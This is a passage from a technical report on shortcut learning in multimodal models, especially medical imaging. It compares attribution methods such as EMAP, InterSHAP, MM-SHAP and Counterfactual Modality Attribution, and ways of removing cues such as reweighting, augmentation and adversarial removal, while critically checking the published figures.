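The score exposed a shortcut in a model called CSS. CSS was the most accurate of three models on VQA-CP, a version of the benchmark in which the common answers differ between the training and test questions. On yes-or-no questions, it scored 83.1% with the right images and 82.5% with the wrong ones. CSS creates extra training examples by masking objects or words, which also balanced the "yes" and "no" answers in its training data. When Gat and colleagues gave an older model the same balance of answers without changing any image or question, its overall accuracy came within about 0.3 points of CSS's.

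On SocialIQ, where a model judges whether a statement about a video is true, shuffling the videos lowered accuracy only from 67.4% to 64.4%. Shuffling the statements lowered it to 57.1%, the same as always giving the most common answer. The true statements tended to be positive in tone, and an off-the-shelf text-sentiment program scored 66.7% with no training on the task.

A high score for an added input can be a good sign. In one task, a model counts the people in a crowd from a picture and a sound recording. The score for sound, scaled by the room for improvement over a trivial guess, was 9% with sharp pictures and 24% with poor ones. (The accuracies published with the second figure imply 14%, so one of the published numbers is probably a misprint.) With either figure, the model relied more on sound when the pictures were poor, which is the purpose of adding sound.

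Shuffling inputs between examples creates combinations that would never occur, such as a man's X-ray with a pregnant woman's record, and the model's response to a contradiction may be a poor guide to how it handles real patients. *SHAPE* (2022) notes that the borrowed input sometimes comes from an example with the same label and sometimes from one with a different label. These cases affect accuracy in opposite directions, so the average can hide both effects.

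Any measure based on accuracy also misses changes that don't alter the answer. In the invented hospital, shuffling the scanner field lowers the best classifier's accuracy from 85% to 50%, a score of 41%. The image finding scores zero because shuffling it changes only the probabilities, not the diagnoses.

### Testing whether the inputs interact

Some tasks require a model to combine its inputs. To answer "What colour is the car?", it has to use the question to decide what to look for in the picture. A model that merely adds a score from the text to a score from the image can't do this. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, test whether a trained model gains anything from combining them. Their method, EMAP, works as follows:

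1. Run the model on every text paired with every image in the test set, including pairs that don't belong together.
2. For each text, average the scores over all images. For each image, average the scores over all texts.
3. Replace each original prediction with the text average plus the image average minus the overall average.
4. Compare the accuracy of the new predictions with the original accuracy.

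The new predictions are the closest match to the model's scores that adding a text score to an image score can produce. Suppose a model outputs +1 when a text and an image agree and −1 when they don't, and half of all pairs agree. The average output for every text and every image is then zero, so the new predictions contain no information. On similar artificial data, EMAP reduced a neural network's accuracy from 99.0% to 53.8%, where chance is 50%. LXMERT's accuracy on VQA v2 fell from 70.3% to 40.5%, so it had been combining question and image.

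Hessel and Lee then applied EMAP to seven tasks based on social media posts, such as predicting a post's sentiment or popularity. On one set of Twitter posts, a model that could use interactions between text and image scored 80.9%, compared with 76.1% for one that could only add their separate contributions. The first model still scored 80.7% after EMAP removed all interactions, so they accounted for little of the difference that researchers would normally credit to them. Removing interactions noticeably lowered the score on only one of the seven tasks.

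This doesn't prove that the tasks need no interaction between inputs. The models may have had too little data to learn one, or may have processed each input too crudely. A model that only adds its inputs together can also still depend on a shortcut. The weights in the invented hospital example add up, so EMAP would leave that classifier's predictions unchanged. EMAP also requires 250,000 runs for 500 examples.

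### Splitting a single prediction

These scores all describe a whole test set, but a doctor may want to know what decided the result for one patient. A *Shapley value*, from game theory, is one player's share of an outcome, calculated by averaging what that player adds over every order in which the players could join. Here the players are the inputs and the outcome is the model's score.

The following log-odds for a diagnosis are invented. Where an original input is not supplied, the model receives a replacement.

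| Original inputs supplied | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1.0 | 27% |
| Image only | −0.5 | 38% |
| Text only | 2.0 | 88% |
| Both | 3.0 | 95% |

The score splits into three parts:

- image = −0.5 − (−1.0) = 0.5
- text = 2.0 − (−1.0) = 3.0
- interaction = 3.0 − (−0.5) − 2.0 + (−1.0) = 0.5

The effects of the text, the image and their interaction sum to 4.0, the full distance from −1.0 to 3.0. The text accounts for 75% of this distance, and the image and the interaction for 12.5% each. The image adds 0.5 if it is added first and 1.0 if it is added after the text, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.75. Averaging in this way gives each input half of the interaction.

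A negative interaction means that the inputs overlap. Suppose the scanner type can be identified from either the text record or the image, and the log-odds are 0 with neither input, 2 with either one and 2 with both. The split is then 2 for the image, 2 for the text and −2 for the interaction. A tester who removed one input at a time would see no change and wrongly conclude that neither mattered. *Lluna* (2026), which describes a method for working with missing inputs, reports a milder overlap on an Alzheimer's dataset. Clinical data and PET scans each improved the predictions, but the gain from using both was smaller than the sum of their separate gains.

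*Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models* (Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, 2024) introduced InterSHAP, which measures the interaction as a share of the total. That share would be 12.5% in the example above. The researchers tested InterSHAP on artificial data with a known rule. The result was 0% when one input determined the answer and 99.7% when the answer required both. With networks trained on the same data, the figures were 0.2% and 98.0%.

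But InterSHAP also gave 57.8% for a network trained on data that contained nothing to learn. EMAP found almost no interaction in the same network because it counts only interactions that improve performance. A high InterSHAP score therefore shows that a model combines its inputs, but not whether this improves its performance. InterSHAP is also less well tested with more inputs. With four, the score fell to 64.1% on data designed to require all of them, partly because the networks had learned the rule less well.

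The size and even the sign of an interaction depend on the scale. In the example, the interaction is +0.5 in log-odds but −0.04 in probability, because a probability already at 88% has little room to rise. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) measures a brain tumour model's raw risk score because the usual exponential form would create interactions the model had not learned. It also repeats its analysis with average, shuffled and zero replacements, a check that would improve most studies of this kind.

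### Counting words and image patches

MM-SHAP, the method by Parcalabescu and Frank, hides individual words and image patches instead of whole inputs. It estimates a Shapley value for each, ignores the signs and adds them up:

text share = total for words / (total for words + total for patches)

The method uses the model's score, not its accuracy, so it works even when the model's answer is wrong. On tests of whether a caption fits a picture, the average text share was 50.7% for CLIP, 41.9% for LXMERT, and between 56% and 62% for four versions of ALBEF.

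Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that LXMERT leans towards the image, and say that this contradicts Gat and colleagues, who found that the model relied more on text. Much of the conflict comes from comparing different tasks. Gat and colleagues used visual questions, where LXMERT lost 41.6 points when the questions were shuffled and 32.5 when the images were shuffled, so text accounted for 56% of the combined loss. MM-SHAP gives text a similar share on visual questions, 51.5%.

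*Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024) extends MM-SHAP to models that write out their answers. *MultiSHAP* (2025) measures interactions between single image patches and single words. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) applies Shapley values to questions about videos and finds that larger models built on language models tend to favour the text. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) corrupts the video, sound or text given to ten models and finds that text has the largest value in every model. In seven of them, at least one input had a negative value because it lowered accuracy, so percentage shares would have made no sense.

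### Why a large share is not a fault

No single value of these figures is correct for every task. In *Lluna*, the leading input was audio on one task, text on several others and clinical data on the Alzheimer's dataset. An image share of 90% would be a good sign in a model that looks for fractures, but the model could also reach that share by reading a hospital's marker in the corner of the X-ray. Like a heat map, a share doesn't show which property of the input mattered.

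A balanced text share doesn't rule out a shortcut either. On a counting task, LXMERT picked the better of two captions 69.2% of the time when the correct numbers were small, but only 42.6% of the time when the wrong captions had the small numbers. This suggests that it was biased toward small numbers regardless of the picture. Its text share hardly changed, from 47.3% to 46.4%. Parcalabescu and Frank present this stability as a strength, since the measure is meant to be independent of accuracy, but someone who monitored only the share would have missed the problem.

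### Counterfactual Modality Attribution

Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, try to connect a share to something a person can inspect. Instead of blanking or shuffling an input, their method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA), looks for small, realistic edits that change the model's answer. It needs only the model's scores for each possible answer, not its internal weights:

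1. Record the model's answer and its log-odds against all the alternatives.
2. Generate edited versions of the image and the text. Two *diffusion models*, generators that learn to restore corrupted data, propose the edits, and the search favours those that make the original answer less likely.
3. Keep edited pairs that change the answer, provided that the new answer survives when the image is slightly corrupted and restored again.
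4. Combine the original and edited inputs in all four ways and split the log-odds into image, text and interaction, as in the example above. If there are several edited pairs, average the results.
5. Compare the three numbers with those for a reference group of other inputs, and flag the most unusual cases.
6. Show a reviewer the edits for each flagged case.

For two inputs, step 4 and InterSHAP use the same arithmetic but differ in their replacements, which in CMA are close to the original. A reviewer learns much more from an edit that removes a hospital marker and changes the prediction from "abnormal" to "normal" than from a share.

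The researchers first trained classifiers to depend on only one input, using pictures of coloured digits with a short text record. CMA assigned 87.7% to the image for the image classifier and 88.5% to the text for the text classifier. Both CMA and InterSHAP identified the right input in all 100 test cases for each classifier. MM-SHAP did so in 97% of cases for the text classifier but only 28% for the image classifier. These errors may arise partly because MM-SHAP ignores whether an effect is positive or negative. Two image patches with effects of +0.3 and −0.3 cancel out in the prediction but add 0.6 to the image's total.

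They then planted cues in only a few inputs. In the digit data, a small corner marker indicated the digit 0 in 2% of inputs, and a line beginning "Site:" revealed the label in another 2%. In OpenI, a public collection of chest X-rays with reports, a hospital marker indicated an abnormal X-ray in 6% of 2,182 studies. The test cases were those where the classifier followed the cue even though the other evidence contradicted it.

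| Measure | Digits | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Detection AUC, CMA | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| Detection AUC, InterSHAP | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| Detection AUC, MM-SHAP | 0.438 | 0.360 |
| Overlap with the planted image cue, CMA | 0.97 | 0.84 |

The detection AUC measures how well a case's unusualness separates predictions that followed a cue from ordinary ones. The overlap is the area shared by the edit and the cue divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match. CMA was no better than InterSHAP at detecting the cues, but it also showed where they were. The best competing method reached an overlap of only 0.56 on the digits and 0.15 on the X-rays.

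When the researchers flagged cases in the most unusual 10%, CMA caught every image cue and 73.8% of the text cues with no false alarms. But the tests used at most 15 cases per group for the digits and 10 for the X-rays. A perfect AUC on so few cases, with a cue the researchers planted, is weak evidence about subtle cues in real data.

The researchers also ran CMA on Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, a commercial model, with 47 skin cases from the NEJM. The average text share rose from 29.8% for the shortest descriptions to 52.7% for the longest, while the image share fell from 41.8% to 16.1%. This fits the finding by Buckley and colleagues that images add little when the text is long, but it doesn't show that the model was wrong to use the text.

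An edit can change the answer by removing real signs of disease, or by making a change no radiologist would consider plausible, so a person still has to judge each edit. The method takes 45 to 71 seconds per input on one graphics processor, which suits an audit better than routine use.

### When the cue is common

CMA flags cases that are unusual for the model, so it would not flag a cue that appears in most of the data. It scores each case by the distance between its three numbers and those of its 25th-nearest neighbour in the reference group. In the tests above, the reference groups had 200 digit inputs or 100 X-rays, with only four examples of each planted cue. A case with the corner marker therefore had at most four close neighbours that also had the marker, and its 25th-nearest neighbour was an ordinary case some distance away. If 60 of the 200 inputs had contained the marker, the 25th-nearest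 neighbour could have been another marked case, and the distance would have been small.

Many of the worst shortcuts in this report are common, so a method that looks for unusual cases can miss them. In the invented hospital, the scanner affects every patient's prediction. Measured against the average patient, it accounts for 54% of the total effect on the log-odds for someone scanned on the portable machine and 59% for someone scanned on the fixed one, so no patient stands out. In the chest drain study, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain, so such a method might flag the untreated patients instead. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that common shortcuts may go undetected, and the same applies to InterSHAP when a tester uses it to look for unusual cases.

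### Probes and toolkits

A linear probe can show that a model's features encode a suspected cue, but not that the output depends on it. Even the first finding requires labels that represent the cue. In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) could predict which folder an OpenI image came from, but they call this a "source proxy" because nobody had confirmed that the folders correspond to hospitals.

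A probe's failure to find a cue isn't conclusive either. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) presents a free toolkit with more than 20 detection methods and compares 13 of them. The researchers looked for traces of sex, age and race in the features of chest X-ray models. Linear probes detected sex but not race, while several other methods flagged both. The researchers suggest that race is encoded in a form that a straight-line boundary can't separate.

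Three of the toolkit's 13 methods raised a false alarm every time on artificial data that contained no cue, so the toolkit counts how many methods agree. In the artificial tests, which used 12 of the methods, requiring at least seven to agree eliminated the false alarms but would have missed a weak cue that only five detected. On CheXpert, six to eight of the 13 methods detected sex as a cue, depending on the model. After excluding the three unreliable methods, only three to five of the remaining ten did. Agreement among methods is therefore moderate evidence at best, and the raw count overstates its strength.

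The toolkit defines a shortcut as information about an attribute that remains in the features once the diagnosis is known. This definition covers only what the features encode, and Cajas and colleagues warn that detecting such information doesn't necessarily mean the model relies on it or that it causes harm. The toolkit also needs a label for each attribute, so it can't find a cue that nobody has thought of.

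One way to test whether a model relies on information it encodes is to change that information and see whether the answer changes. *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) shifted the internal features of vision-language models along the direction that encodes where objects are in a picture, and the scores for the answers changed. With a blank picture, the effect fell from about 0.16 to within 0.04 of zero, so it depended on the image and not just on the wording. The effect was largest in the early and middle layers tested and nearly absent in the last.

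### Matching the test to the question

Each test answers a narrow question, and an audit usually needs several of them.

| Question | Test | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the cue in the data? | Cue-only baseline, including file-level checks | Whether a model learns it |
| Is it in the model's features? | Linear probe, with an untrained network for comparison | Whether the output depends on it |
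| Does the model use it? | Counterfactual edit of the cue alone | Whether the cue is legitimate evidence for the task |
| Does using it do harm elsewhere? | Matched test set, and data from a site where the cue and the answer are linked differently | Which of several differences caused the loss |
| Does the model gain accuracy by combining its inputs? | EMAP | Whether it combines the right evidence |
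| Which input moved this prediction? | Two-input decomposition or InterSHAP, with more than one kind of replacement | What in that input mattered |
| What in that input moved it? | CMA, followed by human review of the edits | Whether a cue that most cases share went unnoticed |

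## When to keep an added input and how to remove a cue

An audit showing that a model relies on an added input isn't enough reason to drop that input. A model can reasonably use a patient's age and a lesion's location on the body, as dermatologists do, because some skin diseases are much more common at certain ages and sites.

Sonuç, Saihood and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable multimodal fusion for skin lesion classification*, measured how much such information adds. They trained a vision transformer on HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 close-up photographs, to distinguish seven kinds of skin lesion, including melanomas and ordinary moles.

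| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Age, sex and body site | 40.59% |
| Image | 90.27% |
| Image and age | 91.11% |
| Image and sex | 92.05% |
| Image and body site | 93.54% |
| Image and all three | 95.02% |

Body site helped most, which makes medical sense. But the published figures don't fit the test set described. According to the paper, the test set keeps the natural mix of lesions, with 1,005 moles among 1,503 images and 18 cases of dermatofibroma, a harmless growth. Answering "mole" every time would score 67%, far more than the 40.59% from patient data. The final model also found every dermatofibroma, and 99.90% of its dermatofibroma answers were right. With 18 cases, a single false alarm would lower that figure to 94.7%. The numbers fit a test set with about a thousand images of each kind of lesion.

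A test set like that would have to include some of the artificial cases the researchers made to balance their data. The balancing method gives each artificial patient an age between those of real patients with the same diagnosis. Moles were the largest class and needed no artificial cases, so a model could rule out a mole whenever an age appeared in no real record. If the test set included artificial cases, part of the gain from patient data could come from this shortcut.

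### Two questions about an added input

Higher accuracy alone doesn't show that an added input should be kept, since the scanner field in the invented hospital also raised accuracy. It is more useful to ask whether the link between the input and the answer would hold where the model will be used, and whether the input adds evidence about the case or repeats someone's earlier judgement.

| Input and task | Would the link hold elsewhere? | Evidence or earlier judgement? |
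|---|---|---|
| Body site, for naming a skin lesion | Mostly, because it comes from the disease | Evidence |
| Age, for naming a skin lesion | Yes, but its strength varies between populations | Evidence |
| Portable scanner, for finding disease on an X-ray | Only where staff use the machines in the same way | Earlier judgement |
| Antibiotic order, for an early sepsis warning | Only where doctors prescribe in the same way | Earlier judgement |
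| Car's speed, for planning a path | Yes for the distance covered, no for whether the road is clear | Both |

A developer can check the first point by training a cue-only baseline at one site and testing it at another. The scanner field in the invented hospital would fail this check. Checking the second point takes someone who knows when and why staff fill in each field. It also helps to check whether the input still improves predictions for patients whom nobody yet suspects of having the disease.

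Sometimes a developer can leave out an added input that fails these checks, as with the robot policies that did better without position input. But leaving it out isn't enough if the main input still contains a trace of the cue.

### Metadata used only in training

A developer can also use metadata during training without giving it to the finished model. *Meta-CLIP* (Luo, Sivanesan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model that learns to match chest scans to radiologists' reports. For each scan, the model has to pick the right report from a small batch. If the other reports belong to scans from different machines, traces of the machine can help it choose. Meta-CLIP therefore gives more weight to wrong reports whose scans came from similar machines and settings. It reads these details from the DICOM header, the technical record stored with a medical image.

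The method multiplies the weight of a wrong report by e^(cK), where K is the similarity of the two scans' settings, from 0 to 1. The published value of c is 2.5 for X-rays, and for CT scans it rises to 0.4 during training. For X-rays, a wrong report from a scan with identical settings counts about 12 times as much as one from a scan with completely different settings. For CT, it counts up to about 1.5 times as much.

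On CT-RATE, a collection of chest CT scans, the average AUC over 18 findings was 0.745, up from 0.731 for CT-CLIP, a similar model trained without the metadata. The score was higher in 21 of 22 subgroups defined by manufacturer or scan settings. On X-rays, Meta-CLIP beat the model it builds on by 0.04 on ChestX-ray14 and 0.02 on CheXpert. A comparison with shuffled metadata would show how much of the gain comes from the scan settings and how much from making the matching task harder in general.

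Luo and colleagues checked how well the CT metadata alone predicted disease. The seven fields they used gave an average AUC of 0.593, while all 43 available fields gave 0.724. A developer who used the whole header would therefore give the model much more information about which patients tend to be ill.

### Reweighting the training data

Reweighting removes the correlation between cue and answer in the training data. The developer groups the cases by diagnosis and cue, then gives each case a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group. In the invented hospital, each of the 450 sick patients with a portable scan gets a weight of 0.56, and each of the 50 with a fixed scan gets 5. Each of the 100 healthy patients with a portable scan gets 2.5, and each of the 400 with a fixed scan gets 0.625. Every group now counts as 250 patients, so the scanner no longer predicts disease and the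 best classifier relies on the image finding. It is right 80% of the time at both hospitals, instead of 85% at the first and 50% at the second.

The cost is that a few unusual patients have a large influence. A standard estimate of the effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

By this formula, the 1,000 weighted patients are worth about 461 unweighted ones. Discarding patients until the groups were equal would leave only 200.

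*SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compares its method, also called SpurCon, with reweighting. The researchers trained simple classifiers on features from a frozen medical image encoder. On CheXpert, the task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the cue was a medical device such as a chest drain. The researchers estimate that about 98% of the training X-rays with a collapsed lung showed a device and about 98% of the normal ones did not. On ISIC 2020, the task was to detect melanoma, and the cue was a ruler in the picture. *Worst-group accuracy* is the classifier's accuracy on the combination of diagnosis and cue it handles worst.

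| Test | Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | None | 35.6% | 63.9% | 0.690 |
| CheXpert | Reweighting | 71.0% | 80.0% | 0.888 |
| CheXpert | SpurCon | 73.0% | 80.7% | 0.889 |
| ISIC 2020 | None | 0.0% | 98.2% | 0.863 |
| ISIC 2020 | Reweighting | 58.6% | 74.8% | 0.835 |
| ISIC 2020 | SpurCon | 65.0% | 80.3% | 0.848 |

Average accuracy is a misleading measure on ISIC 2020 because 98.2% of the test lesions were harmless, so a classifier that called every lesion harmless would score 98.2%. The original classifier missed every melanoma in at least one group, which suggests it was calling almost everything harmless. Average accuracy fell sharply, but the AUC, a fairer measure here, fell by less than 0.03.

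Reweighting may not have removed the cue. The 58.6% accuracy must be for the 625 harmless lesions photographed with a ruler, given the group sizes and the average accuracy. The model still wrongly flagged about 41% of these lesions, compared with less than a quarter of the harmless lesions without a ruler. Some of that gap could come from the lesions' appearance, because doctors may measure the ones that look most suspicious.

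### Distorting the images

Image augmentation trains a model on altered copies of each picture, so that a trace becomes harder to read or less useful. *Invisible Shortcuts* tested this on an image network trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The network's standard training already included some alterations, but adding random colour changes, blurring and conversion to grey consistently reduced its sensitivity to both processing and camera traces. The network also did better on unfamiliar kinds of picture, such as sketches, where its accuracy rose from 26.4% to 30.0%.

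Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, used much stronger distortions to stop chest X-ray models from using race, age or sex. They rotated each X-ray by up to 90 degrees, slanted it, shrank it to as little as 40% of its size and applied a fisheye effect. The AUC fell from 0.954 to 0.826 for recognising Black patients, but only from 0.992 to 0.986 for recognising sex.

Wang and colleagues report that the difference in error rates between racial groups fell by 5.45%, from 0.055 to 0.052, but the confidence intervals overlapped almost completely. The difference in AUC between age groups rose slightly. Disease detection became a little worse, with the AUC falling from 0.744 to 0.724. A less demanding version left the model unchanged and averaged its predictions over twelve distorted copies of each test image. This lowered the racial difference in error rates to 0.047, again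 with widely overlapping confidence intervals.

The right distortions depend on the disease. Converting pictures to grey does little harm when the task is to recognise a car, but it removes the colour a dermatologist uses to judge a mole. Slanting an X-ray or applying a fisheye effect can change the apparent width of the heart relative to the chest, which radiologists use to judge whether the heart is enlarged.

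### Training against a metadata classifier

*Adversarial removal* changes a model's features until a second model can no longer read the metadata from them. Stojnić and colleagues, who wrote *Invisible Shortcuts*, did this with encoders that had already been trained. They added one linear layer, f, which turns the original features x into new features f(x), and a classifier, h, which tries to identify the JPEG setting from f(x). Training alternates between two steps:

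1. Keep f fixed and train h to identify the setting.
2. Keep h fixed and train f to minimise 40 × keep + 20 × separate + 1 × confuse.

The three terms of the second step are averages of the following:

- *keep* = −log σ(f(x)·x / τ), which is small when the new features point in a similar direction to the old ones
- *separate* = −log(1 − σ(f(x)·f(y) / τ)), which pushes apart the features of two images, x and y, that have the same setting
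- *confuse* = KL(1/M ‖ h(f(x))), which is zero when h gives all M settings the same probability

Here σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and τ is a constant set to 0.1. The researchers repeated the two steps ten times. The table compares this procedure with augmentation on the same ImageNet network. Lower is better in every column except the last.

| Method | JPEG setting identified | Camera maker identified | SPD, JPEG | SPD, resizing | SPD, camera | Ordinary accuracy |
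|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 37.3% | 23.8% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 78.2% |
| Augmentation | 30.7% | 21.4% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 77.3% |
| Adversarial removal | 31.2% | 19.4% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 77.2% |
| Both | 24.7% | 18.9% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 76.5% |

Each method lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and using both lowered it by 1.7 points. On other encoders, such as CLIP, adversarial removal either didn't change ordinary accuracy or slightly improved it. It often helped on unfamiliar kinds of pictures, especially for the encoders most sensitive to traces, but sometimes hurt less sensitive ones such as DINOv2.

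The adversarial training used only JPEG labels, yet it also made the network less sensitive to resizing and to the camera. *Invisible Shortcuts* notes that this contradicts *A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma* (2023), in which reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on others. The two findings may be compatible. Compression, resizing and cameras all leave fine pixel patterns, so a layer that suppresses such patterns can weaken all three traces. A watermark and a background have much less in common, so a model that stops relying on one may rely more on the other, which still predicts the answer.

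### Hiding an input at random

Another common method, *modality dropout*, hides a randomly chosen input during training so that the model can't always depend on it. This prepares a model for missing inputs, but it doesn't make an available cue less useful. If a developer hides the scanner field for half the patients in the invented hospital, the model learns to use the image finding when the field is missing. But the scanner is still the better predictor when the field is present, so the best classifier follows it.

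In *Sensing Which Modality Matters*, Yang, Romeres and colleagues (2026) tested modality dropout on a simulated robot with a head camera and two wrist cameras. While the robot drives around, its wrist cameras show only the floor, but covering parts of the wrist images still lowered an ordinary policy's success rate from 42.3% to 15.5%. The success rate of a policy trained with modality dropout fell from 40.0% to 15.5%. When the robot had to handle objects with all cameras working, modality dropout lowered the success rate from 12.5% to 7.5%.

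Random hiding treats a camera the same whether it shows the floor or the object the robot is reaching for. The researchers instead score each camera at each moment by how much of the relevant objects it shows. If a camera shows almost nothing relevant, training penalises the policy for changing its action when that camera's image is corrupted. If a camera shows a lot, training penalises the policy for acting differently when only that camera is intact. The success rate for driving with the wrist cameras partly covered rose to 37.3%, and the success rate for handling objects with all cameras working rose to 16.4%.

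The trained policy runs no slower, but training requires someone to specify the relevant objects and software to outline them in every frame. This approach is hard to apply in medicine, where the relevant evidence may be a faint shadow that nobody has outlined.

### Pairing images that differ in the cue

SpurCon uses metadata to find pairs of images that should have similar features despite a difference in the cue. It works on top of a frozen encoder:

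1. An expert labels ten images for each combination of diagnosis and cue.
2. The method averages the features of the labelled images with the cue and of those without it. It then labels every other image according to the closer average.
3. A small added network learns to pull together images with the same diagnosis and push apart the rest. Pairs from the same patient with different cue labels get the largest weight, 4. Pairs from the same patient with the same cue label get 2, and pairs from different patients get 1.
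4. A simple classifier learns the diagnosis from the new features. For the two medical datasets, it also uses reweighting.

On CheXpert, reweighting alone raised worst-group accuracy from 35.6% to 71.0%, and SpurCon added just two more points. SpurCon added more on ISIC 2020, but Nadir and colleagues had chosen the pair weights using validation images from that dataset. Training with SpurCon on ISIC 2020 took only about eight minutes on one graphics card.

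The method depends on knowing the cue and labelling it reasonably well. When the researchers deliberately made 20% of the estimated ruler labels wrong, worst-group accuracy fell to 54.7%, below the result for reweighting with the original labels.

Two X-rays of the same patient, one with a drain and one without, can also differ in the size of the lung collapse, because the lung may have partly re-expanded after doctors inserted the drain. Training the network to treat the two images alike could then teach it to ignore the size of the collapse as well as the drain.

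### Corrections that fail at other hospitals

A correction that works on the developer's own data may not work elsewhere. For *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from one Boston hospital, using ordinary training and five alternatives, including reweighting and adversarial removal. They measured the *fairness gap*, usually the difference between two groups of patients in how often a model missed a disease. With ordinary training, the gap for an enlarged heart was 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Reweighting and adversarial methods could each close this gap on the Boston data while keeping a similar AUC.

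The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a high AUC in Boston also tended to have a high AUC elsewhere, but the fairness gaps were much less predictable. For the gap between age groups in detecting fluid around the lungs, the correlation between Boston and elsewhere was 0.98. For the gap between groups defined by both sex and race in detecting a collapsed lung, it was −0.50, so the models that looked fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative for five of 16 combinations of disease and patient attribute, and weakly positive for three more.

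Moving a model to a new hospital can create a gap in error rates between groups by affecting one group more than another. On Stanford data, one model trained on Stanford X-rays wrongly labeled sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

Adversarial removal carried over best on average. Choosing the model whose features contained the least information about the patient's group also worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. The published p-values for these comparisons are as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, which is too small to come from 42 test settings alone. They apparently come from comparing 1,000 resamplings of those settings, so they greatly overstate the certainty.

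Phuntsho and colleagues found that only a minority of the medical foundation model studies they reviewed had confirmed tests on independent outside data, so most would not detect such a failure. Multimodal models may be even harder to correct because, according to *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis*, biases can compound across inputs. In Trafton's article *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, a lead researcher of the Boston study, advises hospitals to test outside models on their own patients and, if they have enough data, to train their own models.

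### Removing evidence along with the cue

Adversarial removal can delete evidence of disease, because the disease may help predict the cue. In the invented hospital, the image finding is positive for 69% of patients scanned on the portable machine and 27% of those scanned on the fixed one. Someone who saw only the finding could guess the machine correctly 71% of the time, compared with 55% by always guessing "portable". A method that makes the machine completely unreadable must therefore remove the finding too, leaving nothing useful.

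Stojnić and colleagues could avoid this problem because they recompressed the pictures themselves, so the JPEG setting didn't have to depend on the subject. A hospital can't randomly reassign the scanners in its old records, but it can remove only the information that identifies the scanner among patients with the same diagnosis. In the invented hospital, this would leave the finding intact, because the finding is independent of the scanner within each diagnosis. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of removal, and the kind that ignores the diagnosis had the smallest average fairness gap at other hospitals. But a small gap doesn't prove that the evidence was kept, since a model can also treat two groups equally by performing worse for both.

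Closing the gap in Boston had other drawbacks too. In recognising normal X-rays, models with smaller fairness gaps tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups, so a predicted risk of 30% could be about right for one group and too low for another.

Some attributes directly affect the risk of disease, as sex does for breast cancer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model should then rely on the attribute only as much as its causal effect justifies. That effect is often hard to measure. Race, for example, may affect disease indirectly through income or living conditions, and the strength of that link can vary between places and over time.
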